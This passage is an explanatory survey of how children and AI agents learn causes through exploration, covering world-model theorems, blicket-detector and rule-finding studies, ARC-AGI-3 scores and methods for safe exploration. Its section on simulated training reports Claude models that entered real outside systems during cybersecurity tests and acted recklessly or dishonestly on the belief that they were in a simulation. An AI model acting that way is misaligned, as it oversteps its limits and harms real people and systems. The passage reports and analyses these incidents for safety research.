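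The proof recovers the causal model from the agent's decisions, as in this example adapted from *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025). Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for correctly guessing whether a fan is on, without seeing it. When someone switches the lamp off, the fan is off 70% of the time. Researchers tell the agent that, with probability *q*, someone has switched the lamp off, and that otherwise someone has forced the fan on. The best guess is "off" if 0.7*q* is more than 0.5, so a perfect agent changes its guess when *q* is 5/7. A researcher who sees the guess change at 5/7 can calculate the 70%. If a similar test with the lamp switched on shows that the fan is off only 10% of the time, the lamp must affect the fan.

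The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent copes with every local change to every relevant variable, and with random mixtures of such changes. A local change is one that doesn't depend on the other variables.
- The agent knows which change has occurred. (Coping without being told would require at least as much knowledge.)
- The agent's decision affects its reward but not the environment.
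- The best decision depends on the state of the environment, so no single policy is always best.
- The environment isn't one of the rare, finely balanced cases in which a cause never affects the average reward.

If the agent's decisions are slightly imperfect, its causal model may be slightly wrong and may omit weak causal links. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove a similar result without assuming that decisions don't affect the environment, an assumption that would exclude most robots.

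*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent can pursue many goals in one unchanging environment, its policy contains a model of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The longer the goals the agent can handle, the more accurate the model must be. Suppose an action leads to a particular state half the time, and the agent achieves every goal at least 80% as often as the best possible agent. The probability recovered from its policy is then off by at most 0.11 if it can handle goals with 51 steps, and by at most 0.04 if it can handle goals with 501. An agent that only pursues immediate goals needn't have such a model.

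An agent can pursue new goals in a familiar environment without knowing the full causal graph. Suppose pressing a button turns on a lamp and a fan at the same moment. A robot that knows what the button does can achieve any goal involving the two without knowing whether the lamp drives the fan or the fan drives the lamp. It needs to know that only if conditions change, for instance if someone removes the lamp. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

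They assume that the agent sees the full state of its environment and meets a minimum standard on every goal. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extends the approach to agents that do well only on average and choose partly at random. If such an agent can't see everything, it must have a memory that distinguishes situations calling for different predictions. Even a perfect agent of this kind needn't know what would have happened on a particular occasion if it had acted differently. Nayebi also notes that no theorem of this sort can prove that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

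These theorems concern what a successful agent must contain, and none of them implies that an agent will seek causal knowledge. In Richens and colleagues' own experiment, an agent acquired a world model without looking for one. They trained it on records of random actions in a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions, so it hadn't chosen any of the actions it learned from. As the records got longer, the agent could handle longer goals, and the model the researchers recovered from its policy became more accurate.

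An agent can also need a causal model but have no way to learn it. Richens and Everitt warn that rewarding an agent for adapting isn't enough for it to learn the model if the training data fit more than one causal graph. To get the missing evidence, the agent has to experiment or its designers have to give it records of experiments. If conditions never change, the agent may not need a causal model.

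## Children and artificial agents on the same kinds of task

The theorems of Richens and colleagues describe what an agent must know if it performs well. To learn how real agents acquire that knowledge, and whether they explore as children do, researchers have given both the same kinds of task. A fair comparison is difficult because children and agents bring different experience to the task. By her fourth birthday, a child has spent more than 50 million waking seconds among things that fall, roll and switch on, while a reinforcement learner usually starts with random weights. A language model has never handled a block, but it has trained on a vast amount of human writing, which may include papers about blickets.

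An experimenter can ask a child to find out how a toy works, but a reinforcement learner gets only a reward, which may favour some other behaviour. Trial counts are also hard to compare. If a child works out a toy in 12 tries and a program needs 100,000, the program may be using most of them to learn things the child learned as a baby. Researchers also have to decide what counts as one action. A child moves blocks one by one and then presses a button, while a program may place a whole set of blocks in a single step, and a language model can write pages of reasoning between moves without using up a turn.

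### Mazes

In *Exploring Exploration*, Kosoy, Collins and colleagues (2020) had children aged four and five navigate DeepMind Lab, a three-dimensional game world built for training agents. The children used a controller with the same four movements an agent would have. They first explored a maze freely, then searched for a sweet in a maze with the same layout.

Children who explored the most in the first maze (up to 71% of it) later needed 66 steps on average to find the sweet, while those who explored the least (about 22%) needed 95. The researchers also compared the children's routes with depth-first search, a method that follows each path to its end and then returns to the latest untried turning. At junctions, the children's choices matched this method 90% of the time when they explored freely and 96% when they were looking for the sweet.

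Kosoy and colleagues suggest that the children built a mental map and then used it to find the sweet. But the children always explored first, so they had already practised by the time they searched, and a child who handled the controller well would both explore more of the maze and reach the sweet sooner. When the researchers blocked the direct route in a third maze, how much a child had explored no longer predicted how fast she found the sweet.

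In a second experiment, a trail of apples led some children to the goal. Early results suggested that these children explored less but did no worse when the direct route was later blocked. The researchers expected many reinforcement learners to do worse in that situation, but hadn't tested any. In a later report with the same title, Kosoy, Collins and colleagues compared the moves of 60 children with those of two algorithms, depth-first search and Pathak and colleagues' curiosity-driven agent, and found differences between the children and the algorithms.

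### A blicket detector on a screen

Mazes test navigation, which needn't involve working out causes. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022) built a virtual blicket detector that both children and programs could operate. It had three objects, two of them blickets, and followed either a disjunctive rule, under which one blicket was enough to activate it, or a conjunctive rule, under which both were needed.

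The researchers tested 85 children, most of them four or five years old. About half first watched demonstrations of one machine of each kind. The others saw demonstrations that were consistent with several rules. All the children then had a new machine and as much time with it as they wanted.

An ideal learner that knows the two rules has 11 distinguishable hypotheses, seven disjunctive and four conjunctive. If they are equally likely, testing one object yields an expected 0.95 bits of information and testing a pair yields 0.85. Testing all three reveals nothing, because the machine lights under every hypothesis. The best strategy finds the answer in 3.55 tests on average, and a learner that always picks the most informative next test needs 3.72.

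The children behaved quite differently. On average they lit the machine within 12 to 24 seconds, depending on the group, and then carried on testing for between two and a half and just over three minutes. They ran about 12 tests but tried only four or five different combinations. Of the children who had seen both kinds of machine, 71% produced enough evidence for an ideal reasoner to identify the blickets, compared with 32% of the others. In every group, children were more likely to call an object a blicket if it was one, though they made many mistakes.

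Some of the apparent waste makes sense if the children had more possibilities in mind than the ideal learner. About two-thirds tried the same objects in different orders, and about one in six tested the machine with nothing on it. One child repeatedly put all three objects on the machine in different orders. The ideal learner would expect to gain 0 bits from this each time. But suppose a child thinks there is a one-in-four chance that order matters, and that if it does, the machine will stay dark when she reverses the order. For her, reversing the order has an expected gain of 0.81 bits.

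Kosoy and colleagues favour this explanation, and it fits other studies in which children searched widely for hypotheses. But they didn't ask the children why they repeated tests, and children who kept placing losing blocks in Liquin and Gopnik's game may simply have liked making the machine go. Children who had seen both kinds of machine tried different orders just as often as the other children, so the demonstrations didn't noticeably narrow this part of their search.

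### Learning agents in 2022

The same group then tested the learning programs of the time on the detector. In *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses*, Kosoy, Chan and colleagues (2022) made the task easier for the programs by giving them symbols instead of pictures, letting them place several objects at once, and showing them a result after every action. Once a program ended its exploration, it had to classify each object as a blicket or not, and it gained or lost a point for each answer.

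The researchers trained agents with two standard reinforcement learning methods for up to three million steps. Agents with some memory of earlier results learned to solve the machines they had trained on, but did poorly on held-out machines, such as conjunctive ones after training only on disjunctive ones. When the training included some machines of each kind, the agents could soon tell which rule a new machine followed, but not which objects were the blickets.

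This result has been widely quoted as a contrast with children, but there were only six possible machines, so an agent had very few examples to learn a general method from. Kosoy and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Lampinen and colleagues' agent did learn to experiment on new systems, but it also handled them poorly when its recordings covered too few causal graphs.

Some programs also stopped exploring too soon. One that learned by imitating recordings of random play averaged 0.16 points out of 3. When the researchers forced the play to include 15 exploratory steps before the questions, it averaged 2.37.

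The researchers also described the tests in words to two language models, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, and gave them all the evidence. GPT-3 often named too many blickets, including objects that belonged to a different machine. PaLM did better but was unreliable when the demonstrations left the rule unclear. These results show only what particular methods could do in 2022, and the language models did no exploring.

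### Language models and the unusual rule

Later models could run the tests themselves. According to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, GX-Chen and colleagues (2025) found that language-model agents reliably worked out disjunctive rules but failed on conjunctive ones, much as adults do when an experimenter picks the evidence. GX-Chen and colleagues reduced this bias by having the model list hypotheses and eliminate those the results contradicted. An agent that never considers a conjunctive rule has no reason to test for one, so including such a rule among the hypotheses can change what the agent tries next.

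Newer models have largely overcome this difficulty. In *Separable Pathways*, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved every standard machine of both kinds, although its instructions named the two possible rules. GPT-5 also did well on conjunctive machines in the nexiom study.

### Looking for a yes

A model can consider the right rule and still choose poor tests. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests models for confirmation bias, the habit of seeking evidence that agrees with what one already believes. It adapts a game that the psychologist Peter Wason gave to 29 people in 1960. The player sees three numbers, such as 2, 4, 6, that fit a hidden rule, and proposes other triples to find out whether they fit.

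Suppose a player guesses "even numbers going up by two" when the rule is really "any increasing numbers". If she proposes 10, 12, 14, the answer is yes under both rules, so she can't tell which is right. If she proposes 1, 2, 3, which breaks her own rule, she learns from the yes that her guess was wrong. In Wason's study, the six people who got the rule right at their first announcement had proposed 1.79 triples that broke their own guess for every one that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for the rest.

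Jhaveri and colleagues tested eleven set-ups: Qwen3 in three sizes, each with and without written reasoning, QwQ-32B, Llama 3.3 70B, a DeepSeek-R1 model based on Llama, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All of them proposed more triples that fitted their guess than triples that broke it. The share of games in which they found the rule within 45 turns ranged from 6% (the smallest Qwen3 without reasoning) to 73% (Gemini 2.5 Pro).

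The researchers then borrowed two instructions that help people. One, the "opposites" instruction, tells the player to take a property of the last triple and propose its opposite. The two instructions raised average success from 42% to 56% across the six set-ups with written reasoning. The "opposites" instruction also helped on a blicket detector, raising Qwen3-32B from 57% to 86% but QwQ-32B only from 80% to 82%. Two Qwen3 models trained on tests they had produced under this instruction in the number game also did better on the detector, without being reminded of the instruction.

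A test that fits the player's guess can still be useful. If she guesses "increasing numbers" and the truth is "even numbers going up by two", proposing 1, 2, 3 fits her guess and refutes it. Jhaveri and colleagues mostly used broad rules, for which this kind of positive testing works poorly. The models also had problems other than confirmation bias. Turning on written reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's success from 33% to 41%, even though it then proposed far fewer triples that broke its own guess. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model tested, gained only five percentage points from either instruction, so such advice may help later models less.

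### A rule that changes without warning

*Separable Pathways* set Claude Sonnet 4.5 a harder problem. At first, a pair of objects lit the detector. After this had happened a set number of times, the rule changed without notice, and three other specific objects had to be on the detector together. The study compared the model alone with two assisted versions. One followed a four-stage plan of testing single objects, testing combinations, evaluating, and verifying. The other also had monitors, in which a smaller model checked the record for signs such as a rule that had stopped working. If a monitor found one, it added a new stage to the plan and notified the agent.

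| Version | Correct overall | Answered just as the rule changed | Correct after seeing evidence from the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 35 of 50 | 7 of 50 | 22 of 30 |
| With the plan | 34 of 50 | 14 of 50 | 31 of 33 |
| With the plan and monitors | 45 of 50 | 3 of 50 | 41 of 43 |

The plan helped the agent work out the new rule, and the monitors mainly kept it from answering too early. An agent that answered just as the rule changed had seen no sign of the change, so its wrong answer doesn't show bad reasoning.

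According to *Separable Pathways*, current agents can't revise their set of hypotheses. The first row of the table counts against this, because the model alone found the new rule in 22 of the 30 runs in which it saw any evidence of it. The monitors also provide only a limited kind of revision, because the designers had written "the rule has changed" into them beforehand, so the agent received a hint and didn't have to think of the possibility itself.

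The assistance made no clear difference on two other machines. When the right objects worked only 70% of the time, all three versions were correct in 73% to 77% of runs. When the order of the objects mattered, the model alone solved 20% of the machines and the fully assisted version 30%, a gap that could be due to chance. Most of the children at the virtual detector had tried different orders without anyone suggesting it, but order made no difference on their machine, so they never had to work out such a rule.

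### Games with no instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games in which, unlike in the tasks above, the player isn't told what to look for. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and can use a few keys, an undo button and sometimes click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, and the games contain no words or familiar symbols. Later levels combine what the player has learned in earlier ones.

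To score an agent on a level, the foundation divides the typical number of actions taken by people who completed it by the number the agent took, and squares the result. An agent that takes twice as many actions as people typically do gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Reasoning between moves does not affect the score. The statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, not that any one person could finish them all.

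In March 2026, every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. A hand-built program around Claude Opus 4.6 raised its score on one game from 0% to 97.1% but left it at 0% on another. So the model could read the grid, but the added strategy didn't carry over. Scores then rose quickly. The July figures below come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* and *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the September figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December figure from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

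| Model | When reported (2026) | Standard set-up | With the provider's memory tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | – | 100% |

In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes, and GPT-6 Astra's scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. The provider's tools also preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. With these tools, GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning effort, including none. Keeping what it had already worked out therefore affected its score more than how long it reasoned about each move.

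François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general-purpose tools that any customer can use, but not tools built for the benchmark. The memory tools arguably make the comparison with people fairer, since human players remember their reasoning from one key press to the next.

In a run that scored 98.6% with these tools, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a leading model has figured out how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected agents to need much more exploration than people even when they solved a game. These results are strong evidence that an agent can work out unfamiliar rules and an unstated goal from a small number of its own actions. But the 99.9% run cost about $340 a game, while the human testers earned about $13 for each game they attempted,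 before bonuses.

Astra's records give some idea of how it did this. It wrote short notes on where objects were, what each control did and which steps remained. In a separate set-up that let it run code, it wrote a small program to predict what would happen in a maze with moving guards, then checked the predictions against what happened on the screen.

ARC Prize says the result doesn't make Astra a general intelligence. The games have a narrow format, fixed goals and rules that never involve chance, unlike most of the real world. The scores may also partly reflect practice on similar games. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, and that the model improved much less on a private set of puzzle games. There, it did worse than an older Claude model when a game combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Astra came out even later, so the same concern applies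 to it, although ARC Prize keeps the scored games private and designed them to differ from the public ones.

### Repairing without diagnosing

An agent can also succeed at a task without finding the cause of what it sees. If a faulty dimmer makes a lamp too dim, a brighter bulb restores the light but doesn't reveal what was wrong. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) tested language-model agents on simulated organisms. Each organism had 20 genes that affected one another, three outside signals and three visible traits. One gene or signal was stuck in an abnormal state. The agent could run 31 experiments, such as blocking or boosting a gene, and then had to name the fault before trying to restore the traits.

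| Model | Average score for naming the fault | Average score for restoring the traits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25% | 65% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 20% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 20% | 90% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 10% |

(Doing nothing scores 15% for restoring the traits, because random variation sometimes brings a trait back to normal.)

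A given model did no better when it ran more experiments. Gogleva and colleagues calculated that the available experiments could identify the fault in 53 of the 60 organisms they studied. In some sessions, other faults at first looked as possible as the right one, but an experiment could rule out at least one of them. Agents ran such an experiment in 91% of these sessions, but they named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions.

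The researchers then gave all seven models the same records of experiments, with two possible faults to choose between. When the record included what each fault would predict, the models chose correctly 88% to 100% of the time. When they had to work out the predictions themselves, their accuracy fell to between 51% and 74%, where guessing would give about 50%. Calculating expected information gain requires the same step, since a learner can't tell which test will separate two hypotheses without knowing what each one predicts. This may be why the agents chose experiments that separated the possible faults only slightly more often than random choice would (24% against 19%).

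These figures are slightly unfair to the agents. The researchers used the network's full wiring to work out what results each fault would produce, but the agents had to infer that wiring from at most 31 experiments. An experiment may distinguish two faults only for someone who already knows the wiring, so it is unclear how well a perfect reasoner would have done with the agents' evidence.

Agents that pushed the faulty gene both up and down named it correctly in 71% of sessions, and in 4% when they pushed it only one way. Testing in both directions could make the cause easier to recognise, but an agent that already suspects the right gene is also more likely to test it thoroughly. Gogleva and colleagues cite other interactive tests with a similar gap between completing a task and reasoning about its causes, including *CausalGame* (July 2026), which tests language-model agents in games.

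The gene study appeared in November 2026, but the newest Claude model it tested was Opus 4.6 and the newest GPT model was 5.1. Opus 4.6 had scored 0.5% on the games that Astra later almost completed. Astra regularly checks its predictions against the next screen, which is similar to the step the older models failed at, so current models would probably name more of the faults.

However, Astra's score can't show that the gap has closed, because ARC-AGI-3 rewards winning, which corresponds to restoring the traits rather than naming the fault. A player with a wrong idea of the rules would probably waste moves on later levels, but she doesn't need to understand rules that never affect whether she wins. A more direct test would be to stop the agent between levels and ask it what would happen if it did something it had never tried.

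## Dangerous exploration and ways to make it safe

A player of an ARC-AGI-3 game can safely press an unfamiliar key to find out what it does, because the worst possible result is a lost level. But a household robot that turns an unfamiliar tap may release gas. Some actions have results that can't be undone, and the robot may not know which ones until it has acted. Safe exploration means learning by trial without causing irreversible harm.

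Designers can guard against the hazards they know about, for example by making a robot mower stop its blades whenever its wheels leave the ground. This works for a machine that can go wrong in only a few ways, but a robot that does many jobs in many homes will meet hazards that its designers didn't anticipate.

The usual exploration methods ignore danger. An agent that acts at random is as likely to pick a harmful action as a harmless one, and an agent with a novelty bonus treats an untried hazard as a promising option. Purposeful exploration can do more harm than random moves because it can take a robot as far as a distant staircase, while random moves tend to cancel out before the robot gets there.

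Burda and colleagues noticed that their random network distillation agent tended to interact with dangerous objects in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Once it had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates, or stepped on and off disappearing bridges. They suggest that such situations stay novel because they are hard to get into, so the agent has seen them less often than safe ones. The agent also lost little by dying, since its novelty reward carried on into the next game.

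### An agent that tries everything

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from every mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, drop this assumption and prove that thorough exploration then ends badly. Their theorem has three premises:

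- The agent eventually does about as well as possible in every computable environment, meaning any world whose probabilities a computer program could calculate.
- The real environment never lets the agent collect nearly the maximum reward for ever. The researchers call this the "No Heaven" assumption.
- Opportunities for destruction keep arising. Some recognisable situation recurs in which a fixed course of action would destroy the agent with at least a certain probability.

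The first premise requires only that an agent do as well as it can from wherever it has ended up. An agent that has fallen into a pit still counts as optimal if it does as well as anything could from inside the pit.

Suppose a robot passes a live cable every day. After touching it five times and gaining nothing, the robot decides never to touch it again. But everything it has seen also fits a world that is identical to the real one except that a sixth touch brings the maximum reward forever. A program could generate that world, so the robot has to do well there too, and it can do so only by touching the cable again. After the sixth touch, the same argument applies to a seventh. The No Heaven assumption rules out the case where the robot already has nearly the maximum reward and so has little to gain. The robot must therefore keep trying the cable, along with every other course of action that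 a program could specify. Cohen and colleagues call this result the "Try Everything" lemma.

If each touch has at least a probability ε of destroying the robot, then

chance of surviving *n* touches ≤ (1 − ε)^*n*

With ε at 1%, the chance of survival is at most 37% after 100 touches and 0.7% after 500. It approaches zero as the touches continue, so the robot is certain to be destroyed unless the opportunities stop arising. Cohen and colleagues call an agent whose opportunities do stop "incapacitated", because anything as capable as a person normally has many ways to destroy itself. They note that psychiatric hospitals treat even a pen as a means of self-destruction.

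The proof applies to any event, not only the agent's own destruction. If the robot keeps getting chances to burn the house down, it will eventually do so or lose the ability to. But the theorem puts no limit on how long this takes, so it could take longer than any robot's working life. A robot can also be "incapacitated" in a way its designers want, for example when every blade in its workshop has a guard.

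### Which premise to give up

Designers could violate the No Heaven assumption on purpose by giving the agent nearly the maximum reward for ever. An agent that recognised this could stop exploring, but its behaviour would then be fixed. This wouldn't protect existing agents that meet the theorem's standard of optimality, because Cohen and colleagues find that those agents try everything anyway.

A more natural choice is to stop requiring the agent to be optimal in every possible world. One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never find out and might be missing a great deal. An agent that maximises its expected reward by Bayes' rule can likewise accept that it might miss something valuable by not trying it.

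Suppose one button always gives a reward of 0.5. A second button gives nothing at first, but may start giving 1 at some unknown step and continue from then on. The agent believes there is a one-half chance that the second button will never give a reward and a one-quarter chance that it does from the start, and it discounts rewards by 10% per step. On a scale where always using the first button is worth 0.5, trying the second once at the start is worth 0.59. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward falls to about 1%. Another try is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent stops trying the second button and will never find out if it starts giving rewards at step 101.

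Stopping is reasonable here, but it doesn't make the agent safe in general. The agent stops because it judges another try not worthwhile, and it bases that judgment on the possibilities it started with. If it had never considered that the button might start a fire, its first press would have seemed just as low-risk.

Cohen and colleagues therefore propose an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor. At each step, Mentee either takes the action that looks best given its current beliefs or lets the mentor choose. It calculates how much it expects to learn about the world and the mentor's habits if the mentor takes over for a while. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control.

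They prove that the chance of handing over shrinks to zero and that Mentee eventually earns at least as much as its mentor. Mentee starts with a finite number of bits of uncertainty, so it can't go on forever expecting to learn another bit from each handover. It may also surpass the mentor, since it doesn't simply copy what the mentor does.

The researchers tested Mentee on a grid of 100 squares, each with a one-in-five chance of holding a trap that took away 30 points at every step from then on. Some squares gave a point three times out of four. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than the mentor and better than three agents of the kind covered by the theorem, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of its steps.

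The mentor already knew where the traps were, which was the hardest knowledge to acquire, so the experiment shows how an agent can use such knowledge, not how to acquire it. Mentee can still destroy itself while following its own beliefs if it wrongly generalises from safe squares to a dangerous one. Having the mentor veto dangerous actions would be better if it could recognise them, but people avoid many dangerous actions only because they would never think of them. Cohen and colleagues compare the arrangement to childhood, when parents make the surroundings safe enough that a child may break an arm but not her neck. They call for more theory about the "parenting" of artificial agents.

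### Curiosity and control near lava

Without a mentor, an agent needs something in its own reward to keep it away from danger. *From Curiosity to Competence* tested whether empowerment could do this in a grid world with lava, which killed the agent, and slippery ice, which made its movements unpredictable. The agent started in a corner and had to get through a narrow gap between walls and lava. Beyond the gap, it could reach a larger area by a short route over ice or by a longer, more reliable one.

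Researchers placed agents with different intrinsic rewards in a grid with ice and lava, and ran each agent five times for 10,000 steps. The agent that sought information gain discovered the most, but it often died because it kept trying to predict the ice and slid into the lava. The agent that sought empowerment never died, because it never left its starting position. An agent rewarded for the sum of the two explored most of the grid and made more discoveries per death.

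To see why the sum helps, suppose an agent can gain 1 bit of information from an unfamiliar square. On ordinary floor, it can reliably step forward, turn left or turn right, which gives it 1.58 bits of empowerment. Suppose also that it has no control on ice.

| Square | Information gain | Empowerment | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar floor | 0 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Unfamiliar floor | 1 | 1.58 | 2.58 |
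| Familiar ice | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar ice | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The combined agent prefers new floor to old floor, and old floor to new ice. In theory, an agent that seeks only information should also lose interest in the ice once it has learned how slippery the ice is, but in practice its estimate of information gain often counted the ice's randomness as something still to be learned.

A second agent, which had to learn its own description of the world from pictures, benefited less clearly from combining curiosity and empowerment. In a further test with new layouts, agents trained with curiosity did better when the layouts were predictable, and agents trained with empowerment did better when they were random. Agents trained with both rewards generally did at least as well as those trained with either one.

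In this world, though, death only ended an episode, and the agent started again with its memory intact. It could recognise and avoid what it couldn't control partly because it had slid before. A good ratio of discoveries to deaths is little use to an agent that can die only once. Control also doesn't guarantee safety, since a robot with reliable steering can still drive off a cliff.

### Starting from a cautious policy

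Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, give the agent some protection before its first real action. They start with a cautious policy, trained in a simulator or on old records, that is safe but performs poorly. Their program, SOOPER, lets the agent try a better policy in the real world while it keeps count of costs such as collisions. Leaving out the discounting of later costs, an action has to pass this check:

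cost so far + pessimistic cost of taking this action and then following the cautious policy < safety budget

If the budget is 10 and the robot has accumulated a cost of 4, it may take an action with a pessimistic cost of 5. If the action's pessimistic cost is 7, the cautious policy takes over. The pessimistic estimate includes a penalty for the robot's uncertainty, so it falls as the robot learns, and the robot can then take actions that the check once ruled out.

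The agent does its bolder exploring in its own learned model of the world and earns a bonus there for going where the model is uncertain. An imagined run ends as soon as it would have triggered the cautious policy, and the agent receives a low estimate of what that policy would then have earned. This gives it a reason to find a route that is both better and safe enough to finish.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode and the agent's performance approaches that of the best safe policy. The proof assumes that the cautious policy is as safe as the designers believe. It also assumes that the world is smooth, meaning that similar actions in similar situations have similar results, with known limits on how quickly the results can change. The theorem about trying everything doesn't apply to SOOPER because smoothness rules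 out worlds like the one the robot with the cable had to allow for, in which the sixth touch was nothing like the fifth. The smoothness assumption can fail at a cliff edge, where a few centimetres can determine whether the agent falls.

SOOPER always stayed within its safety limit in five simulated tasks whose physics differed from those the cautious policy had trained on. It also did at least as well as any rival method that stayed within the limit. The researchers then trained a remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, the car stayed within the safety limit throughout and ended with about twice the reward of the cautious policy.

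The limit applies to the expected cost, so it permits rare disasters. A policy that costs 500 in one run out of 100 and nothing in the others has an average cost of 5, which is within a limit of 10. The method also needs someone or something to return the agent to a starting position after each episode. This isn't always possible, for example after a robot has flooded a cellar, and Wendl and colleagues name learning without such resets as a problem still to solve.

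### Practising only in a simulation

An agent could instead do all its exploring in a simulation, where it can die and start again. This protection lasts only while the agent stays in the simulation. A simulation also contains only the causes that its builders put in, knowingly or not. The language-model agents on their island learned a lot about throwing cubes in a world without air resistance, but nothing they tried there could have taught them about wind.

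In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. They were pursuing their assigned tasks, without any curiosity reward. The incidents are still relevant to exploration because they show what can happen when an agent acts in the real world as if its mistakes had no consequences.

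One model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was a complete replica, although most of the evidence suggested otherwise. It stopped when it later realised its mistake, but usually continued when the researchers reran the session from earlier points. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Stronger hints that its surroundings were real had little effect on its behaviour, and it stopped only when the researchers made the evidence unmistakable.

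Anthropic found no single cause, but suggests that models may tend to assume they are in a simulation when they are unsure, because so much of their training takes place in one. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 had justified reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. They were simulated, so those episodes gave it no chance to learn what would happen if the assumption were wrong.

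Even a justified belief that it is in a simulation is a poor reason for an agent to risk harm. Suppose the agent is 95% sure, and an action would gain it 10 points but do 1,000 points of damage in the real world. The expected damage is 50 points, which is more than the gain, so the agent should not take the action.

Training can also teach an agent to stop. Anthropic used exercises in which the task is impossible and only accepting failure earns a reward. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, a version of Mythos 5 trained with more exercises about limits averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released version. In a simulated replay of the most serious incident, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. The newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that the situation was fake, so it is hard to know what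 they would do in a real one.

These events were rare. A search of about 481 million records found no other case as serious, although the assessment leaves out a separate incident that British government testers reported. Simulation is still a sensible place to start, and SOOPER's cautious policy can come from a simulation. But the agent still needs some reason to be careful when it leaves the simulation, or when it wrongly believes it is still inside.

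### Rewarding the robot for people's control

A robot that seeks its own empowerment may gain control in ways that harm other people. Its designers could instead reward it for increasing a person's empowerment. Breaking her leg or burning down her house would greatly reduce what she can do, so the reward discourages many irreversible harms without the designers having to list them.

A robot that maximises a person's options can still fail to help her. Suppose a woman wants to glue the arm back on a figurine. While the arm is loose, she can set it in any of eight positions, which gives her 3 bits of control. Once the glue dries she has none, so a robot that maximised her control over the figurine would hide the glue. People often want to close off options, as when they sign a lease or get married. Increasing one person's control can also reduce someone else's. If the robot gives one tenant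 sole use of the thermostat, his flatmate loses all control over the heating.

A more basic objection is that exploration can cause the harm the reward is meant to prevent. The reward makes flooding the woman's cellar a bad outcome, but it doesn't identify which valve would do so. To predict how its actions will affect her options, the robot needs a causal model of her house, and it could cause the flood while learning one. Human empowerment may be a better aim than the robot's own empowerment, but the robot would still need a mentor, a cautious starting policy or some other source of knowledge about what not to touch.

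### Understanding without acting

In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed separating understanding from action. Their "Scientist AI" would have no goals to pursue in the world. One part would develop theories to explain observations, and another would use the theories to answer questions, giving probabilities that reflect its uncertainty. People could also use it as a guardrail, by asking how likely another agent's planned action is to cause harm and blocking the action if the probability is too high.

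The Scientist AI couldn't flood a cellar by turning a valve. But observation alone can't settle many causal questions, as with the lamp and the fan, so somebody has to intervene. The Scientist AI could learn from records of past experiments, much as Lampinen and colleagues' agent did. For anything new, it would have to suggest an experiment for a person or another machine to carry out. Safety would then depend on whoever approves the experiment, who may understand it less well than the system that suggested it.

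The guardrail is likely to be least reliable for actions unlike anything on record, which is where exploration needs it most. Small risks also add up. If people allow any experiment with at most a 0.1% chance of disaster, then 1,000 independent experiments at that limit carry a 63% chance of at least one disaster. Separating the two jobs still has a clear advantage over letting an agent explore for itself, because somebody can consider a dangerous idea before anyone acts on it.

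### Would a maximally curious AI be safe?

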